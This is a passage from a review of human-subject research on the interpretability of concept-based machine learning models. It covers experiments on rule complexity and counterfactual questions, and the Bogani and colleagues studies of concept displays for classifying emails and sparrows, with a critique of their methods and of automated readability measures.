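| One more appearance of each condition | 0.9 to 1.9 seconds, not significant | 0.06 to 0.07, not significant |
| Counterfactual instead of prediction | 9 to 21 seconds | 0.3 to 1.0 |

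More complex rules did not make people significantly less accurate. Lage and colleagues think this is because they asked participants to put accuracy before speed, so difficulty showed up as extra time. People made more mistakes on counterfactual questions. In the experiment on length, the odds of answering these correctly were about a fifth to a quarter of the odds for prediction questions. This is a concern for concept models, because much of their appeal is that people can ask what would happen if a concept were different.

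The result for new concepts is also some evidence against splitting a model into small steps. When the researchers named a combination of conditions and used that name in later lines, people took 8 to 13 seconds longer than when the whole combination was written in one long line. *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), an earlier paper from the same research, found the same preference for a single complex line. Small steps shorten the table of cases, but a reader has to find each definition and remember it.

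However, the names in these experiments were new to the participants, whereas a model that defines "sellable" through "ripe" uses a word people already know. Schmid and colleagues found in 2016 that intermediate concepts sometimes speed up predictions if people recognise them. Neither result shows how people would read a hierarchy of familiar concepts.

The experiments also did not test rules nearly as complex as the albatross rule. The rule sets had at most ten lines, not counting definitions. The experiments did not vary negation, and they lengthened the rules' conclusions rather than their lists of conditions. The rules were always right, so participants never had to decide whether to trust them.

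### Concept models as decision support

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people make better decisions when they can see and change a model's concepts. Participants were native English speakers from the UK, recruited online, and made every final decision themselves. In one study, 363 people classified emails as legitimate or fraudulent. In the other, 342 classified photographs of birds as Le Conte's or Savannah sparrows.

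The models used six concepts and a weighted sum, so the studies tested concept displays rather than logic rules. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four conditions:

- no support;
- the model's answer only;
- the answer and the six concepts, shown in blue if the model had detected them and in grey if not;
- the same display, but participants could click on a concept to change it and see whether the model's answer changed.

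Everyone classified ten items without learning whether they were right. The model was correct on eight of the ten and wrong on two.

| Support | Emails classified correctly | Sparrows classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 73% |
| Answer only | 81% | 79% |
| Answer and concepts | 83% | 82% |
| Answer and changeable concepts | 83% | 83% |

All three kinds of support improved accuracy on emails, but on sparrows only the two concept displays were significantly better than no support. Neither display was significantly better than the answer alone in either study, so the full-group comparison does not show that adding concepts helps much.

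The concepts seem to help people in some cases. When the model misclassified an email, people who saw its concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% of the time for those who saw only its answer. In the sparrow task, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one of a photograph's concepts, compared with 79% when they changed none.

About a third of the people who could change concepts never did. Excluding them raises that group's accuracy on sparrows to 86%, which is just significantly better than the answer alone (p = 0.049). Bogani and colleagues base their case for the interactive display largely on this result. But the exclusion undoes the random assignment, because people who bother to click may also look more carefully at the birds. The researchers acknowledge this but reply that the same exclusion did not help as much in the email study. It still raised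 the odds of a correct answer there from 1.65 to 2.04 times the odds with no support, so greater diligence remains a plausible explanation.

People with support also did worse on average when the model was wrong. Based on the published averages, unaided people correctly classified roughly 70% of the sparrows that the model got wrong, compared with 60% for people who could change the concepts. The difference was not significant, but it suggests that some people followed the model when it was wrong.

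People in all four groups were about equally confident in their email decisions. On sparrows, people who could change the concepts were more confident than those without support, with medians of 4 and 3 on a scale from 0 to 6. Overall trust in the model did not differ significantly between the kinds of support. However, people who did change concepts were less likely to think that the model could do better than a human novice. This could be a healthy response to seeing its mistakes.

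Bogani and colleagues conclude that concept models help most when the task feels difficult, the concepts are easy to recognise and users interact with the model. Their two studies differ in all three respects, and also in how well the encoders worked. On test emails, the encoder detected only 7% of the requests to open an attachment. The researchers also renamed some concepts for readability. For example, the encoder had learned "curiosity", but users saw "update notification". The weaker results on emails could therefore come from poor concept predictions or misleading names rather than from the concepts being subjective.

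The display did not fully pass the forecasting test either. The instructions warned that the same detected features could lead to different answers, because the model's answer also depended on how strongly it detected each one, so two emails with identical blue and grey boxes could get opposite classifications. Using hard concepts and one fixed rule would prevent this.

The studies were limited to two classes, six concepts and non-experts. In the sparrow study, the researchers excluded 38% of the participants, mostly for failing attention checks, and these failures were concentrated in the group without support. They then assigned the last 151 participants to the groups that still needed people. The results did not change when they analysed only the first 400 participants. They also chose photographs that showed every concept clearly, which CUB photographs often don't.

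Earlier studies were much smaller. Bogani and colleagues describe one by Furby and colleagues (2025), in which people played blackjack with help from a concept model. Being able to change concepts seemed to help, especially when the model was often wrong, but each condition had only 13 participants and no one played without support.

### What the rule papers measured instead

Debot and colleagues state in the checklist of their 2024 paper that it involved no research with human subjects. Their evidence that the Memory Reasoner's rules are readable comes from their own inspection and from automated measurements. The evaluations of the Deep Concept Reasoner and the hierarchical model described earlier also relied on automated measurements.

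Matching known rules shows that training can find the correct rules for a problem where they are already known, but not that people can use them. The 20-condition rules for MNIST addition, for example, count as perfect matches whether or not anyone could apply them in full.

Counting terms is easy and lets researchers compare models. Bogani and colleagues limited their models to six concepts partly because earlier work suggested that people find long lists impractical. But a count treats all terms alike. In the experiments by Lage and colleagues, a newly defined concept took readers as much time as five or six extra lines. The horned lark's formula would also seem only slightly harder than the meadowlark's if judged by its number of terms.

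Simulated corrections use the dataset's labels, so they show how a model responds to a person who never makes a mistake or loses patience. In the sparrow study, people changed 33% of the wrong concepts and 5% of the correct ones. At these rates, a participant shown 60 concepts, six of them wrong, would fix about two errors and introduce almost three new ones. Some of the changes were probably experiments rather than corrections, because the instructions also invited people to explore. Even so, steady improvement under simulated corrections is closer to an upper limit on what users will achieve than to a forecast.

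The questions Lage and colleagues asked about aliens would test the albatross rule more directly. Researchers could show people the printed rule and a bird's concept values, ask them what the model will predict, and then ask whether that prediction would change if the wings were black.
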